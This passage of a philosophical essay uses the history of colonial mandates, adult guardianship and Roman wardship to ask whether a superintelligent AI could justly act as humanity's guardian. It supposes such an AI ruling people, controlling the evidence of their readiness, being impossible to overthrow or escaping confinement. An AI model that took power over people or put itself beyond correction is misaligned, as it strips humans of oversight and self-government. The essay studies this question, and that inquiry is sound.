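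One argument for doing so was that the guardian largely controlled the evidence. A colonial government that trained no engineers could truthfully report a shortage of engineers, so the test rewarded neglect. Another was that people learn to govern by governing. Lord Lugard, a former colonial governor who sat on the Mandates Commission, had similarly suggested in 1931 that a young state might best complete its development independently, even if it needed help for a while.

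Official estimates of readiness also had a poor record. In 1954, a UN mission to Tanganyika suggested that it could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years, and Britain objected to setting any timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961. The UN set a ten-year limit on Italy's trusteeship of Somaliland at the start, and the territory became independent in 1960 without anyone having to certify that Somalis were ready.

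Independence on these terms was not always safe. Belgium's trust territory of Ruanda-Urundi became the separate states of Rwanda and Burundi in July 1962, and within two years attackers in Rwanda had killed thousands of Tutsi. The violence had begun in 1959, under Belgian rule, so a defender of testing could say that an examiner would have seen the killings coming. But more time under Belgian rule might well have made things worse, since Belgian officials had sharpened the division by issuing identity cards that labelled people as Hutu or Tutsi.

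The last trust territory was Palau, a group of Pacific islands with fewer than 20,000 people. The United States had governed it since the Second World War as part of a larger territory where it also tested nuclear weapons. A dispute over these weapons, more than doubts about its readiness, delayed Palau's independence. Its voters had adopted a constitution that barred nuclear weapons unless three-quarters of them agreed, while the United States wanted a compact that would give it control of Palau's defence and allow its nuclear-armed ships to visit. In seven votes between 1983 and 1990, a majority favoured the compact but fell short of three-quarters. Palauans then lowered the threshold to a simple majority, approved the compact in 1993 and became independent on 1 October 1994. Like Iraq, Palau became independent on terms that gave its former guardian military rights.

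### How far the comparison goes

Many of these peoples left guardianship when their guardians, or the UN, stopped requiring a readiness test. Iraq, the one mandate that formally passed, did so after its guardian had set a date for independence. But dropping the test was not enough by itself, since Namibia still waited almost thirty years for independence after the UN rejected such tests in Resolution 1514.

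The UN's decision to drop the test of readiness does not show that an AI guardian should drop it too. The UN could do so because the incapacity the test was supposed to measure was largely a fiction that served the rulers. In March 1920 an elected congress in Damascus declared Syria independent. A few weeks later the Allies assigned Syria to France as a people not yet able to stand alone, and in July a French army took the city. The defeat showed that the Syrians had a weaker army than the French, not that they were unable to govern themselves.

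People might really be incapable compared with a superintelligence. If nobody could tell a safe pathogen experiment from a catastrophic one, a unanimous vote that unpreparedness was no reason for delay would not change that. The mandates are better evidence about guardians than about this kind of incapacity. Many colonial officials sincerely believed that the people they ruled were not ready, but their sincerity was very weak evidence that they were right. An AI that reported the same about humanity might be right, but people would be in roughly the position Van Rees was in in 1931, having to check the report with only the information that the guardian had given them.

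## Adults under guardianship with no expected end

Most adults under guardianship have no set date or test that would end it. Wood and Pogach (2018) write in *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* that adult guardianship in the United States usually lasts a lifetime. Releasing people without asking whether they are ready, as the UN eventually did with colonies, would not help a man who must decide whether to sell a house he no longer recognises.

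### Where permanent incapacity comes from

Permanent incapacity is a lack of capacity that nobody expects to end. Courts and lawmakers have used this phrase or similar ones for three very different situations.

Some adults under guardianship have a real and lasting incapacity. A man with advanced dementia, or a woman born with a cognitive disability so severe that she may never learn what money is, could not manage an estate even with a lawyer's help or a new law. They could leave guardianship safely only if medicine improved their abilities.

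The law can also ascribe incapacity to people who are capable. A Roman woman who had managed her own farms for twenty years might still need a guardian's approval to sell one. Her way out was a change in the law, since she had nothing to learn or recover from.

Finally, guardianship can produce the incapacity that seems to justify it. Suppose a court appoints a guardian for a woman after a head injury, and her brain heals within two years. By then the guardian has paid all her bills and always spoken to her doctors for her, so she doesn't know what her rent is or which pills she takes, and she will fail if a judge tests her on them. Before the test, she needs her bank statements, some practice and help from someone who does not work for the guardian.

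One person can be in all three situations at once. A man with a mild intellectual disability may be unable to understand a mortgage contract. His family may wrongly assume that he can't choose his friends either, and after years without choosing any, he may become bad at it.

### How an adult gets out

A court can end a guardianship and return the ward's powers to her, which lawyers call restoration of rights. Wood and Pogach list three grounds. The ward may have regained the ability to decide, she may now have enough help from others to decide without a guardian, or new evidence may show that she does not meet the legal criteria for guardianship. Jamie Beck, a 27-year-old in Indiana, left guardianship on the second ground, with a written agreement naming people who would help her make her own decisions.

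Someone has to ask the court to restore a ward's rights. In Virginia, the ward, the guardian or anyone acting for the ward can ask, according to JLARC's *Improving Virginia's Adult Guardian and Conservator System* (2021), an audit for the state legislature. Professional standards for American guardians require them to ask when a ward regains capacity or wants to challenge the arrangement. Some guardians do, but Wood and Pogach report that others oppose restoration, either to protect the ward or because they have money at stake. They describe a woman in Washington, DC, whose relative became her guardian during a medical emergency so that someone could consent to life-saving treatment. She survived and went to a nursing home, which she later wanted to leave. She seemed able to live outside it, but the guardian would not help her plan the move, and she had to go to court to get her rights back.

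Judges mostly rely on a clinician's report and on their own impression of the ward in the courtroom. Some also hear from friends, relatives and care workers, who may know better than a doctor whether she can shop and cook. In *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), the National Council on Disability doubts that the usual screening tests do much to establish whether someone needs a guardian. In one test, the person draws a clock showing a particular time. This can help detect dementia, but a badly drawn clock does not show that someone cannot decide where to live.

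The burden of proof for ending a guardianship varies by state. Under a model law that two states follow on this point, the ward has to present only a basic case, and anyone who opposes her must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that she still needs a guardian. Wood and Pogach count seven states where the person seeking release must show that it is more likely than not justified, and eight that require clear and convincing evidence from that person. Justice Jabar of Maine's highest court described a case in which a probate court kept a man called L. under guardianship because he had not met the stricter standard. Maine also requires clear and convincing evidence to put someone under guardianship in the first place. If the evidence is mixed, a court that applies the strict standard to both decisions will keep a ward under guardianship even though it would not appoint a guardian for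 a free man on equally mixed evidence.

### How often it happens

In 2017 Erica Wood, Pamela Teaster and Jenica Cassidy published the first data on the restoration of wards' rights from more than one state, in the ABA Commission on Law and Aging's *Restoration of Rights in Adult Guardianship*. They found only 275 cases in four states over three years. Nobody can calculate a reliable rate from this because states keep poor records of how many wards they have. When the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, started a national data project in 2025, it still listed how long guardianships last and how they end as unanswered questions.

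A few states have better figures. JLARC found that Virginia courts restored the rights of about 30 people between October 2018 and March 2021, out of roughly 12,000 adults under guardianship, or about 0.25%. Saucier's *Public Guardianship for Adults* (2023) reports that 1,368 adults in Maine had a state agency as their guardian in 2022. That year, 140 of these guardianships ended because the ward died and three because the ward regained capacity. Nebraska's *Office of Public Guardian 2025 Annual Report* (2025), which has the newest figures, reports that the office served 369 people in the year to October 2025 and that 33 of its cases ended, 29 by death, two by transfer to another guardian and two by restoration.

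Much of this probably reflects real incapacity. JLARC expects that most wards will never improve, and public guardians in particular look after people who are very ill and have nobody else. But nearly half of Virginia's wards were under 45, so old age and dementia cannot explain all of it. In Nebraska, 86% of the office's wards had a mental health diagnosis. The National Council on Disability notes that such conditions often come and go, while most guardianship orders have no time limit. But about three-quarters of the Nebraska wards also had a cognitive impairment, which is less likely to pass.

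During the same year, people asked Nebraska courts to make the office guardian of 124 adults. Four of these adults regained capacity before a court appointed the office, so the courts dismissed their cases. Among the 369 people the office already served, two regained their rights. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because half of the requests came from hospitals and doctors, whose patients may have been in a temporary crisis. Still, if the courts had moved faster, those four people might now be under guardianship and trying to end it.

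Courts also make some doubtful findings at the start. The National Council on Disability cites a 1994 study of ten states in which a quarter of guardianship hearings lasted less than five minutes and judges granted 94% of the petitions. In 2009 a committee of Utah's courts complained that judges removed people's rights with "all the procedural rigor of processing a traffic ticket". In Maine in 2021, 76% of people without a lawyer ended up under full guardianship, compared with 56% of people with one, according to figures quoted in the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview*. A Lincoln County official told The Maine Monitor that this was probably correlation, not causation. People who can find a lawyer and argue their case may well be more capable to begin with.

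A guardianship order makes it harder for the ward to get a lawyer. *Lawyers for Legal Ghosts* (Kohn and Koss, 2016) explains that wards typically lose the power to make contracts, and many lawyers will not take on a client who cannot legally hire them. Only twelve states guarantee a court-appointed lawyer to someone seeking release. This is a clear case of produced incapacity, since the order a woman wants to challenge is what prevents her from hiring a lawyer, even if she was able to hire one the day before it was issued. Virginia did not even require its orders to state that wards could ask for release.

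English figures suggest that more wards might succeed if more of them reached a judge. *Taking capacity seriously*, a review of disputes in England's Court of Protection, cites a study of people detained for their own protection. In 8 of 52 completed challenges (15%), the court found that the person had capacity or did not meet the capacity requirement for detention. The share would probably be lower among all wards, because people who bring such challenges are more likely than other wards to have capacity.

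Courts also depend on guardians for information about their wards. Teaster and Shealy (2023), in *Applying a Bill of Rights for People Under Guardianship in Rural Areas*, examined every new adult guardianship over three years in one part of rural Virginia and found that no guardian's report noted any improvement in the ward's mental or physical health. The reports may be accurate, because dementia and intellectual disability were the most common conditions, but guardians who had stopped looking for improvement would also have reported none.

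### Rome's light-minded women

Roman law kept many adult women under guardianship for centuries. The common justification was that women were light-minded and easily deceived, but the jurist Gaius, in a legal textbook from around AD 160, called this "more specious than true". He observed that women of full age managed their own affairs. In some transactions the guardian gave his approval as a formality, and a magistrate often forced him to give it.

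Some guardians did keep a real veto. If a woman's guardian was her father or the man who had freed her from slavery, he could usually stop her from making a will or selling her most valuable property. Gaius openly said this was because these men stood to inherit if she died without a will. The rules were strictest where the guardian had most to gain, even though the official justification was the ward's weakness.

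Roman guardianship of women weakened long before it disappeared. The emperor Augustus exempted freeborn women who had three children, and freedwomen who had four. He wanted more citizens, and the exemption had nothing to do with a woman's ability to judge contracts. A few decades later, Claudius abolished the automatic guardianship of freeborn women by their father's male relatives. A woman could also use a sham sale of herself to replace her guardian with a more obliging one. Guardianship of women had faded by the fourth century, and Justinian's lawyers left it out when they compiled Roman law in the sixth.

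Many Roman women remained wards in name after their guardians had lost the power to stop them. Nobody had to certify that women had become wiser for this to happen, but a magistrate had to be able to give the guardian orders. If guardians could have ignored the magistrate, their role would have been much harder to reduce to a formality.

Legislation also ended coverture, the rule behind Blackstone's line about husband and wife. American states began removing its property rules in 1839, and Parliament removed most of them in 1870 and 1882, both without requiring wives to pass a test of competence first.

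### People who will never meet the standard

Better laws and lawyers can do little for someone whose incapacity is real, but other people may still owe her a serious attempt to restore her capacity. *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, a study of patients with severe mental illness in a secure hospital, found that their capacity scores improved over time, although the researchers could not tell why. The paper appeals to a principle of reciprocity, under which a society that limits someone's autonomy should offer treatment that has at least a possibility of restoring it, but some people have no prospect of recovery.

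In *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan writes about human beings whose mental capacities and potential have been no higher than a chimpanzee's from birth. The philosopher Eva Kittay has questioned whether such comparisons make sense. McMahan replies that every human brain passes through stages of this kind before and after birth, and that its development could stop at one of them.

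McMahan first asks whether these people are badly off. Most of us would say yes, because they have much less than humans normally have. He finds this standard unreliable because what is normal for humans changes. If our descendants became far more intelligent, the norm would rise, and by that standard our remote ancestors would become worse off although nothing in their lives had changed. He still thinks a radically limited person's life contains less good than most lives, however well others care for her, because she cannot have friendships based on deep mutual understanding or the satisfaction of achieving something difficult.

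No guardian could therefore give her a life as good as other people's. McMahan suggests aiming for what he calls equality of fortune, under which she should come as close to the best life her nature allows as other people come to the best theirs allows. If most people live about two-thirds of the way up the range open to them, she should live about two-thirds of the way up hers. He accepts that the principle would also cover animals, but thinks it would mostly require people to leave them alone.

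An AI guardian that followed the principle of equality of fortune would have to help people live about as well as humans can, but would not have to make them its equals. Its defenders could argue that a healthy and peaceful humanity was already near that level. A weakness of this argument is that most people can run their own lives. A woman who will never understand what a decision is loses little when someone else makes hers, but an ordinary adult who spent her life as a ward would miss something she could have had, and so would live less well than she was able to. The principle would support permanent wardship only if people could no longer govern themselves, or if self-government mattered less to a good human life than most people think.

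McMahan also believes that if doctors could give a radically limited adult normal abilities, she would survive the change, but so little of her mental life would carry over that she would have little reason to want it for her own sake as she is now.

McMahan's last point is more alarming for potential wards. He thinks humans have a higher moral status than animals because of their greater mental capacities. If "posthumans" were further above us than we are above animals, it might be permissible to sacrifice one of us for their sake when it would be wrong to sacrifice one of them. People can avoid this conclusion by denying that moral status rises with mental capacity, but that is hard to reconcile with how they treat animals. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan observes that most people would allow surgeons to kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human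 life, but would never allow them to kill a human being with the same abilities. He thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained the difference.

### Which kind would humanity's be?

An AI guardian might sincerely report that people were permanently unable to govern themselves. This could be true in the way it is true of a man with dementia, if no amount of teaching would let anyone follow the decisions that mattered. It could resemble the Roman claim that women needed guardians, if people could manage well but the rules required them to govern as well as the AI. Or people might have lost an ability they once had, because the guardian had held all the records and made all the decisions for sixty years.

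The reason people are under guardianship may differ by subject. They might be incapable of judging the safety of a new pathogen, wrongly classed as incapable of running their schools, and out of practice at running a central bank. A new law could give them back control of the schools. Giving them back the bank would also take years of training, and neither the law nor the training would enable them to judge the pathogen's safety.

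Whether humans would still have capacity also depends on what they would need to be able to do. Humans have run cities, courts and armies for thousands of years, often badly, and no judge would have put them under guardianship for it. If capacity means doing these things about as well as humans always have, they would keep it after a superintelligence arrived, but if it means coping in a world that a superintelligence has made, they could lose it without becoming any less intelligent.

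## Whether capacity is a fixed threshold or depends on who is cleverest

If capacity depends only on the ward, as guardianship law assumes, a superintelligence could arrive without anyone losing capacity. The philosopher Daniel Wikler thought people's capacity was less secure than that. He raised the problem in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979), whose title uses the then-standard term for people with mild intellectual disabilities, and returned to it in "Paternalism in the Age of Cognitive Enhancement" (2009).

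### Wikler's argument

Wikler's later essay is about humans who have improved their own minds. Suppose that most people became so intelligent that a normal adult of today seemed to them as a person with a serious intellectual disability now seems to a normal adult. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Normal adults may restrict some adults with intellectual disabilities for their own good, for example by controlling their money.
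2. They may do so because those adults are less able to reason about their choices and foresee the results.
3. Enhanced people would surpass normal adults in the same abilities by just as much.
4. If a gap in ability justifies restricting one group, an equal gap justifies restricting another.

Therefore the enhanced majority may restrict normal adults for their own good.

According to Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, Wikler tentatively accepts that enhanced people may restrict the liberties of the unenhanced, at least in some circumstances, and thinks they might even have a duty to do so. He has in mind restrictions that people now accept for others, including limits on voting, financial decisions and freedom of movement. He does not think that equal rights depend on equal intelligence. A society can give every competent adult the same civic status while admitting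 that some are much cleverer than others, but a person's status then depends heavily on whether they count as competent.

The argument doesn't require the superior party to be human. A superintelligence would satisfy the third premise more easily than enhanced people would, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to look for a flaw in the second premise.

### Tall, or tall enough

Wikler distinguishes a relative view of competence from a threshold view. On the relative view, competence is like being tall, which depends on how tall other people are, so a superintelligence would make everyone incompetent as soon as it started working. On the threshold view, competence is like being tall enough to reach a shelf. Extra height doesn't help someone who can already reach it, and other people's height makes no difference. On this view, normal adults are competent because they can handle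 the ordinary business of life, even if enhanced people could handle it more easily.

The relative view has odd results even if nobody is enhanced. A brilliant economist could take charge of her neighbours' savings, then lose control of her own to someone more brilliant, until only the cleverest person alive was free. Law and medical ethics mostly avoid this by tying competence to the particular decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* does. *Capacity and the competent patient*, teaching notes on *Deciding for Others* by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, explains that they treat competence as a threshold. People's abilities vary by degree, but for any given decision a person is either able enough to make it herself or needs someone else to make it.

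The threshold view blocks Wikler's argument as long as the threshold stays where it is, but he also argued that society decides how high to set it.

### Who decides how hard life is

Wikler contrasts life on a farm with life in a modern city, where a mild disability matters more. A man who does well on a farm, where he knows the work and the neighbours, might be in debt within a year of moving to a city where he has to compare phone contracts and dispute a gas bill. His mental abilities have not changed, but he now lives in a place that normal people built at a level of difficulty that suits them. They could make it easier, perhaps by requiring one standard lease and a month to cancel any purchase. More people could then run their own lives, though everyone else would lose some choice and convenience. So where the threshold lies is partly a question of justice between those who gain from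 a complicated society and those who cannot cope with it.

Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, observes that adults already run political institutions too complex for young children and some disabled adults to take part in, and that most people think adults are entitled to do this. An enhanced majority capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might have the same right to replace our institutions with its own, even if this shut us out of politics. Douglas counts this as a possible harm of enhancement, because it would become permissible to exclude ordinary people in a way that would wrong them today.

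Ordinary people might answer that they have a right to live in a society simple enough for them. But they have rarely recognised that right in people with intellectual disabilities, who mostly have to cope with the world as it is. To claim it consistently, ordinary people would have to be willing to make life simpler for people with intellectual disabilities now.

Technical progress does not obviously make life more demanding. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* (2021) suggests that advanced societies need more and more cognitive ability to manage complex processes and emergencies such as climate change. This is more plausible for people who run a power grid than for those who only use the electricity. A driver can now cross a continent without reading a map, while a modern office worker sent back to an eighteenth-century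 village might soon go hungry. A kind superintelligence could make private life easier still. It would be more likely to make collective decisions harder, such as whether to allow a new kind of research on pathogens, or whether a treaty drafted by two AI systems contains a trap.

### Schrag's two classes

Two years before Wikler's first paper, the philosopher Francis Schrag raised a similar worry by considering childhood in *The Child in the Moral Order* (1977). His article opens with an imaginary people called the Namuh. The strong and knowledgeable Tluda ruled the weak and ignorant Dlihc, sometimes harshly, and said that they did it out of love and would release them one day. Most modern moral philosophers would condemn such a society, but the story describes adults' rule over children, with "human", "adult" and "child" spelled backwards.

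Schrag looks for a trait that would justify treating the two classes differently. The trait must sharply separate older from younger people, bear on whether someone can live without a guardian, and appear at around the age when childhood legally ends. Walking and talking come far too early. Puberty comes at about the right time, but the ability to have children has no clear connection with being able to look after oneself. The ability to support oneself also fails as a test, because a child model may earn a good living and a sick adult may earn nothing.

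Rationality is the usual answer to what separates adults from children, but Schrag thinks it fails whether defined loosely or precisely. If it means understanding one's situation and weighing the alternatives, it develops so gradually that the line could just as well be drawn at eleven or thirty-one as at twenty-one. The psychologist Jean Piaget offered a more exact criterion, a stage of abstract reasoning that begins at about twelve and that researchers can test for with problems about pendulums. But many adults seem never to reach this stage, and a child who reaches it may still know too little about other people to survive alone.

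If adults and children differ only in degree, the usual reason for overruling children could extend to adults. Schrag imagines a world so complicated that most adults would be in the position children are in now. A far-sighted minority might foresee that others would be miserable in twenty years because of their choices about diet or family size, just as parents foresee how leaving school at ten would harm a child. Schrag notes that adults already accept being overruled in some cases, such as needing a doctor's permission to buy powerful drugs.

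Schrag nevertheless ends by defending a firm boundary, though he would consider lowering it to fourteen or fifteen. He admits that the gradual picture fits the facts of human development better, but argues that how a society describes adulthood affects how its members treat one another, and that a sharp line strongly protects people from others who would like to run their lives. Without it, people would have to rely on finding benevolent guardians. He expects that such guardians would almost certainly end up exploiting their wards, because they would lack the natural sympathy parents have for their children. He considers it far safer to let adults make their own mistakes. Schrag accepts that some readers will call this a "noble lie", but replies that everybody would believe it for their own good.

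This is a good argument against human guardians, and the history of the mandates supports it. It is weaker against a benevolent superintelligence, because Schrag's objection is about the odds of finding a benevolent guardian, and here we assume one has been found. But people deciding whether to accept such a guardian could not assume that it was benevolent. They would have to judge its motives from outside, and a mistake would be worse than with any human guardian.

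### The liberal reply

In 2023 the philosopher Gentzel answered Wikler with what he calls the liberal argument to protect cognitive "normals". He argues that classical liberalism lets competent people restrict incompetent people for their own good, but does not let enhanced people restrict normal people, because normal people can run their own lives however much more capable enhanced people are.

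Gentzel's reply refutes the relative view for anyone who accepts liberal principles. It should also hold if the gap in intelligence were much wider, because a being a million times cleverer than a competent woman does not make her any less competent. But the reply protects her only while she remains competent. If the enhanced majority made contracts, courts and medicine so complicated that she could no longer manage, the same liberal principle would permit the majority to restrict her. Liberals would need a further principle about how far the powerful may raise the demands of ordinary life.

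### Whether there could be a second threshold

Buchanan also defends a threshold for moral status, which is how much a being counts morally compared with others. He argues that once someone can reason about what to do and hold others to account, getting better at these things does not raise her status. An enhanced person would be more capable, as a gifted judge is, but her interests would count no more than anyone else's.

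The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replies that there may be further thresholds higher up. He borrows Douglas's distinction between strong thresholds, beyond which no improvement makes any difference, and weak ones, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish uses weak thresholds. Two intermediate students may differ a good deal without either belonging in the advanced class.

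A fixed threshold and one that depends on who is cleverest both fit everything anyone has observed. Competent adults have equal status despite differing in intelligence, but their differences might all be moderate, like those within the intermediate class. Human experience therefore gives no direct evidence about a gap far wider than any between humans. Buchanan says nobody has given a convincing account of what a higher status would be based on. Agar replies that this is to be expected, because people who fully understood the relevant kind of reasoning would be able to do it, and would then have the higher status themselves. *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas 2013) also argues that Buchanan's response to fears about beings with higher status fails.

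Agar goes further and suggests that, on questions of moral status, we should in principle defer to sincere beings who lack our mental limits. He compares this to accepting from better mathematicians that 0.99 recurring equals 1, although it still seems absurd to him. The comparison makes the case for deference look stronger than it is. A short proof shows that the two numbers are equal, and mathematicians with nothing to gain from the answer have checked it many times. A superintelligence that reported its own superior status would be the only source for that claim, and it would benefit from being believed. Agar thinks it would be wrong to risk creating such beings, since their needs would take precedence over ours.

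Even if Buchanan is right about status, people could still become wards. A man with advanced dementia may have the same moral status as his daughter and still need her to run his bank account. Equal status limits what a guardian may do to someone for others' benefit, but it does not show that the person can manage without a guardian.

### Harder tests for riskier choices

The threshold that Buchanan and Brock propose for competence also varies. As *Capacity and the competent patient* explains, they require more ability for more dangerous decisions. A patient needs to understand and reason better to refuse a treatment that would keep her alive than to accept it. This seems sensible in a hospital, where a mistaken refusal may be fatal. But it means that people could lose the capacity for a decision because the stakes had risen, even if they understood it as well as before.

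A test of capacity that gets harder as the choice gets riskier may also let an assessor who disagrees with a choice demand more ability from the person making it. In 1978 a Tennessee court found Mary Northern incompetent so that surgeons could amputate her gangrenous feet. An appeal court upheld the decision, but the operation never took place and she died in hospital. Her case is hard because she was neither clearly capable nor clearly incapable. People who wanted to leave an AI guardian would be refusing a kind of life-sustaining treatment. If the guardian believed that leaving was dangerous, it would apply its hardest test to them, and might require almost no ability from people who were happy to stay.

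Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, argue against using a single test of competence. They describe Medhi, a man with moderate dementia who takes pride in helping others. He cannot grasp that a drug trial is meant to study the drug's effects rather than cure his leukaemia, so it seems right that someone else should decide whether he joins. He has also given blood for years and knows what that involves, but he cannot remember the difference between blood and plasma long enough to compare donating them. A standard test would bar him from consenting to give blood, because it requires a patient to communicate a choice, understand the facts, appreciate how they apply to him and reason about the options.

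They therefore divide competence into two rights. The power to give consent requires only the capacity to value something, which many people with dementia keep. The right to stop others from interfering for one's own good requires more, namely the capacity to be responsible for one's decisions. Neither depends on how clever anyone else is. People living alongside a superintelligence would still value things and be responsible for most of their choices. But they might be unable to take responsibility for a risk that none of them could understand, and the guardian would have a better claim to overrule them on that risk. On this account, people could lose the final say on pathogens while their decisions about homes, work and marriage remained fully binding.

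### When a gap in competence justifies rule

Decisions about pathogens affect everyone, so they are a matter of political power as well as private choice. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2019) asks when a difference in competence could justify giving some people more power than others, which he calls epistocracy. He starts with paternalism towards individuals. He thinks a "competence gap" can sometimes justify it, but only if the person falls below some threshold of competence and interfering prevents sufficiently serious mistakes. Someone who is quite competent keeps her right to choose even if another person would choose better.

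A wider gap in ability between AI and humans mainly affects the second requirement, because a superintelligence could prevent many more mistakes than a wise human, making interference more beneficial. Whether people fell below the threshold would still depend on them and on the decisions they faced. An advocate of AI rule would therefore have to show that people fell below it, as well as that the AI was far more capable.

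But Estlund also thinks that political power is harder to defend than private choice, because a voter helps to rule other people. A man who lives on crisps mostly harms himself, but if he votes for a government that neglects dam safety, other people may drown. Nearly everyone already accepts some threshold of competence for voting, since children cannot vote. Estlund asks why the threshold should be no higher than it is. He leaves the question open and insists only that defenders of democracy owe an answer.

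His own answer is that basic political arrangements need a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including many mistaken ones. Graduates given extra votes might govern better, but other citizens could reasonably suspect that people who get degrees differ from everyone else in ways that skew their judgement. Citizens could similarly suspect that a superintelligence's training had given it a bias nobody had found. A century of good government would weaken that suspicion, although much of the evidence that the government had been good would come from the superintelligence itself.

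Estlund recognizes that refusing the better ruler means accepting worse and less just decisions. The loss might be small enough to bear if the better rulers are graduates, but refusing a superintelligence might mean suffering wars it would have prevented and diseases it would have cured. A very wide gap in ability therefore challenges the case for equal political power more than the case for private freedom, even if every voter is as competent as before.

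### A toy model

Some of these disagreements come down to how fast the demands of self-government rise compared with people's ability to meet them. Suppose that human ability has a score of 100 and grows by 2% a year through enhancement, while AI ability grows by 20% a year. To manage their own affairs safely, people would need a score of 150 at the start. After *t* years:

human ability = 100 × 1.02^*t*

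required ability = 150 × (1.2^*t*)^*p*

People can leave wardship when their ability meets the requirement. The exponent *p* measures how strongly that requirement depends on the AI's ability. The requirement is fixed if *p* is 0 and rises in proportion to the AI's ability if *p* is 1, as implied by the view that capacity is relative to whoever is cleverest.

| Power *p* | Yearly change in the requirement | Years until exit |
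|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −0.9% | about 14 |
| 0 | none | about 20 |
| 0.05 | +0.9% | about 38 |
| 0.1 | +1.8% | about 258 |
| 0.2 | +3.7% | never |

With a fixed requirement, people get out after about 20 years, even though the AI is by then about 42 times as able as it was at the start and its lead is still growing. At a power of 0.05, they reach the required score of about 212 after 38 years. At 0.2, the requirement grows faster than their score, and after fifty years they have reached 269 but need 929. The dividing line is a power of about 0.11, where the requirement and their score both grow by 2% a year. The negative power in the first row represents a world in which AI makes self-government easier.

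Ability has no such scale, and every number here is invented. Ability is also not a single quantity, so people might reach the required level at different times for different decisions. The model shows only that two people could agree about how clever humans and machines will become and still disagree about whether wardship would last for decades or forever, because they disagree about *p*.

If Wikler is right that societies set their own level of difficulty, *p* is partly a matter of choice. A guardian could keep *p* low by building institutions that people can understand and repair, though it could not remove every danger from more powerful technology. It could also raise *p* unintentionally by making the power grid, the courts and the hospitals a little better and a little harder to understand each year.

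## Whether a kind guardian is still a master

A guardian that kept institutions simple enough for people to run would be doing them a favour that it could withdraw whenever it chose. Some philosophers, who call themselves republicans after the Roman republic, think that people who depend on such favours are unfree even if the guardian never behaves badly.

### The horse on a loose rein

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, retells an example from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. A rider lets a bridled horse wander wherever it likes. Pettit says the horse is still not free, because it can do so only while the rider is willing. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a human version. An employer could fire a worker for speaking out about the government, but at election time he lets her say what she likes. Pettit thinks she has latitude but not liberty, because she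 needs his permission.

The employer dominates the worker because he could interfere at will in choices that matter to her. For Pettit, interference includes removing an option, penalizing it and misleading someone about it. An AI that never used force could therefore dominate people if it could decide what they believed about their choices. Isaiah Berlin gave the name negative liberty to the more familiar idea that freedom is the absence of interference. By that standard, the worker is free until her employer interferes. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues for applying the republican standard to AI.

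Nobody can protect a citizen against every possible interference, so Pettit proposes an "eyeball test" for how much protection is enough. People are secure enough if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of anyone's power to interfere. A defiant slave has good reason to fear her master even if she doesn't fear him, so she fails the test. People who adored their AI guardian and never thought about its power could still fail it too.

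The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks being set beneath another person as an inferior is a deeper wrong than being subject to their power. Pettit tests this view on Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Pettit argues that, on Kolodny's view, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were full of goodwill and perhaps even regretted his power. Pettit thinks she would still need the law to change. Kolodny also holds that only a natural person can make someone an inferior. If so, a superintelligence could rule everyone without making them anybody's inferiors, unless people were giving it orders.

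### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if computers ever took control, they might keep people as pets "if we're lucky". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has since said that people want to be the family pet. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even this lucky outcome would be a disaster. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
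2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will, even if it never does.
3. A ruler can interfere at will unless people can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it.
4. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, however friendly it was.

Therefore a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and they would not be free.

Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating superintelligence, people have strong reason to halt the research that might lead to it.

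The third premise explains why republicans can accept taxes and police. A democratic government constantly interferes with its citizens, but it has to give them reasons, and they can check its power if the reasons don't convince them. Sparrow allows that a superintelligence might consult people about everything and act only as an executive carrying out their wishes, but he thinks this would not be enough, because the final check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it.

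This premise need not apply to human governments, even though few populations could defeat their own army in battle. Governments need soldiers, clerks and engineers, who are citizens themselves and may refuse orders. Elections and courts also depend on officials who will obey the result. A superintelligence that ran the power grid and the weapons itself would need no such cooperation. The fourth premise is easier to doubt. Sparrow himself calls it "an article of faith" among writers on superintelligence that such an AI could thwart attempts to limit its power. If people had a reliable off switch, the argument would fail.

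None of the premises mentions guardianship, so by Sparrow's standard an AI that had resigned as guardian would still dominate people if it could take over again whenever it liked. Pettit's distinction between having power over someone and possibly gaining it later limits this conclusion. An agent that has such power now dominates the person, however unlikely it is to use it. If the agent might only gain the power later, the person has reason to worry in proportion to the probability but is not yet dominated. A superintelligence confined to a laboratory with no way out would be only a possible master. If it could talk its way out whenever it wanted, it would be hard to deny that it already had the power.

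### Whether God would be a master too

Luck replies by applying the same argument to God. God could interfere in people's lives at will, nobody could overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe that God does. Others would accept the conclusion. The nineteenth-century anarchist Mikhail Bakunin wrote that if God really existed, it would be necessary to abolish him.

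Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God, whose goodness follows from knowing everything and being free of irrational influences. Someone who hopes for this God hopes for a ruler who cannot go wrong. The comparison with AI is imperfect because nobody can make a machine good by definition, and people can still decide whether to build one. But it does show that a person who would welcome a perfectly good God cannot consistently hold that uncontrolled power is always unacceptable.

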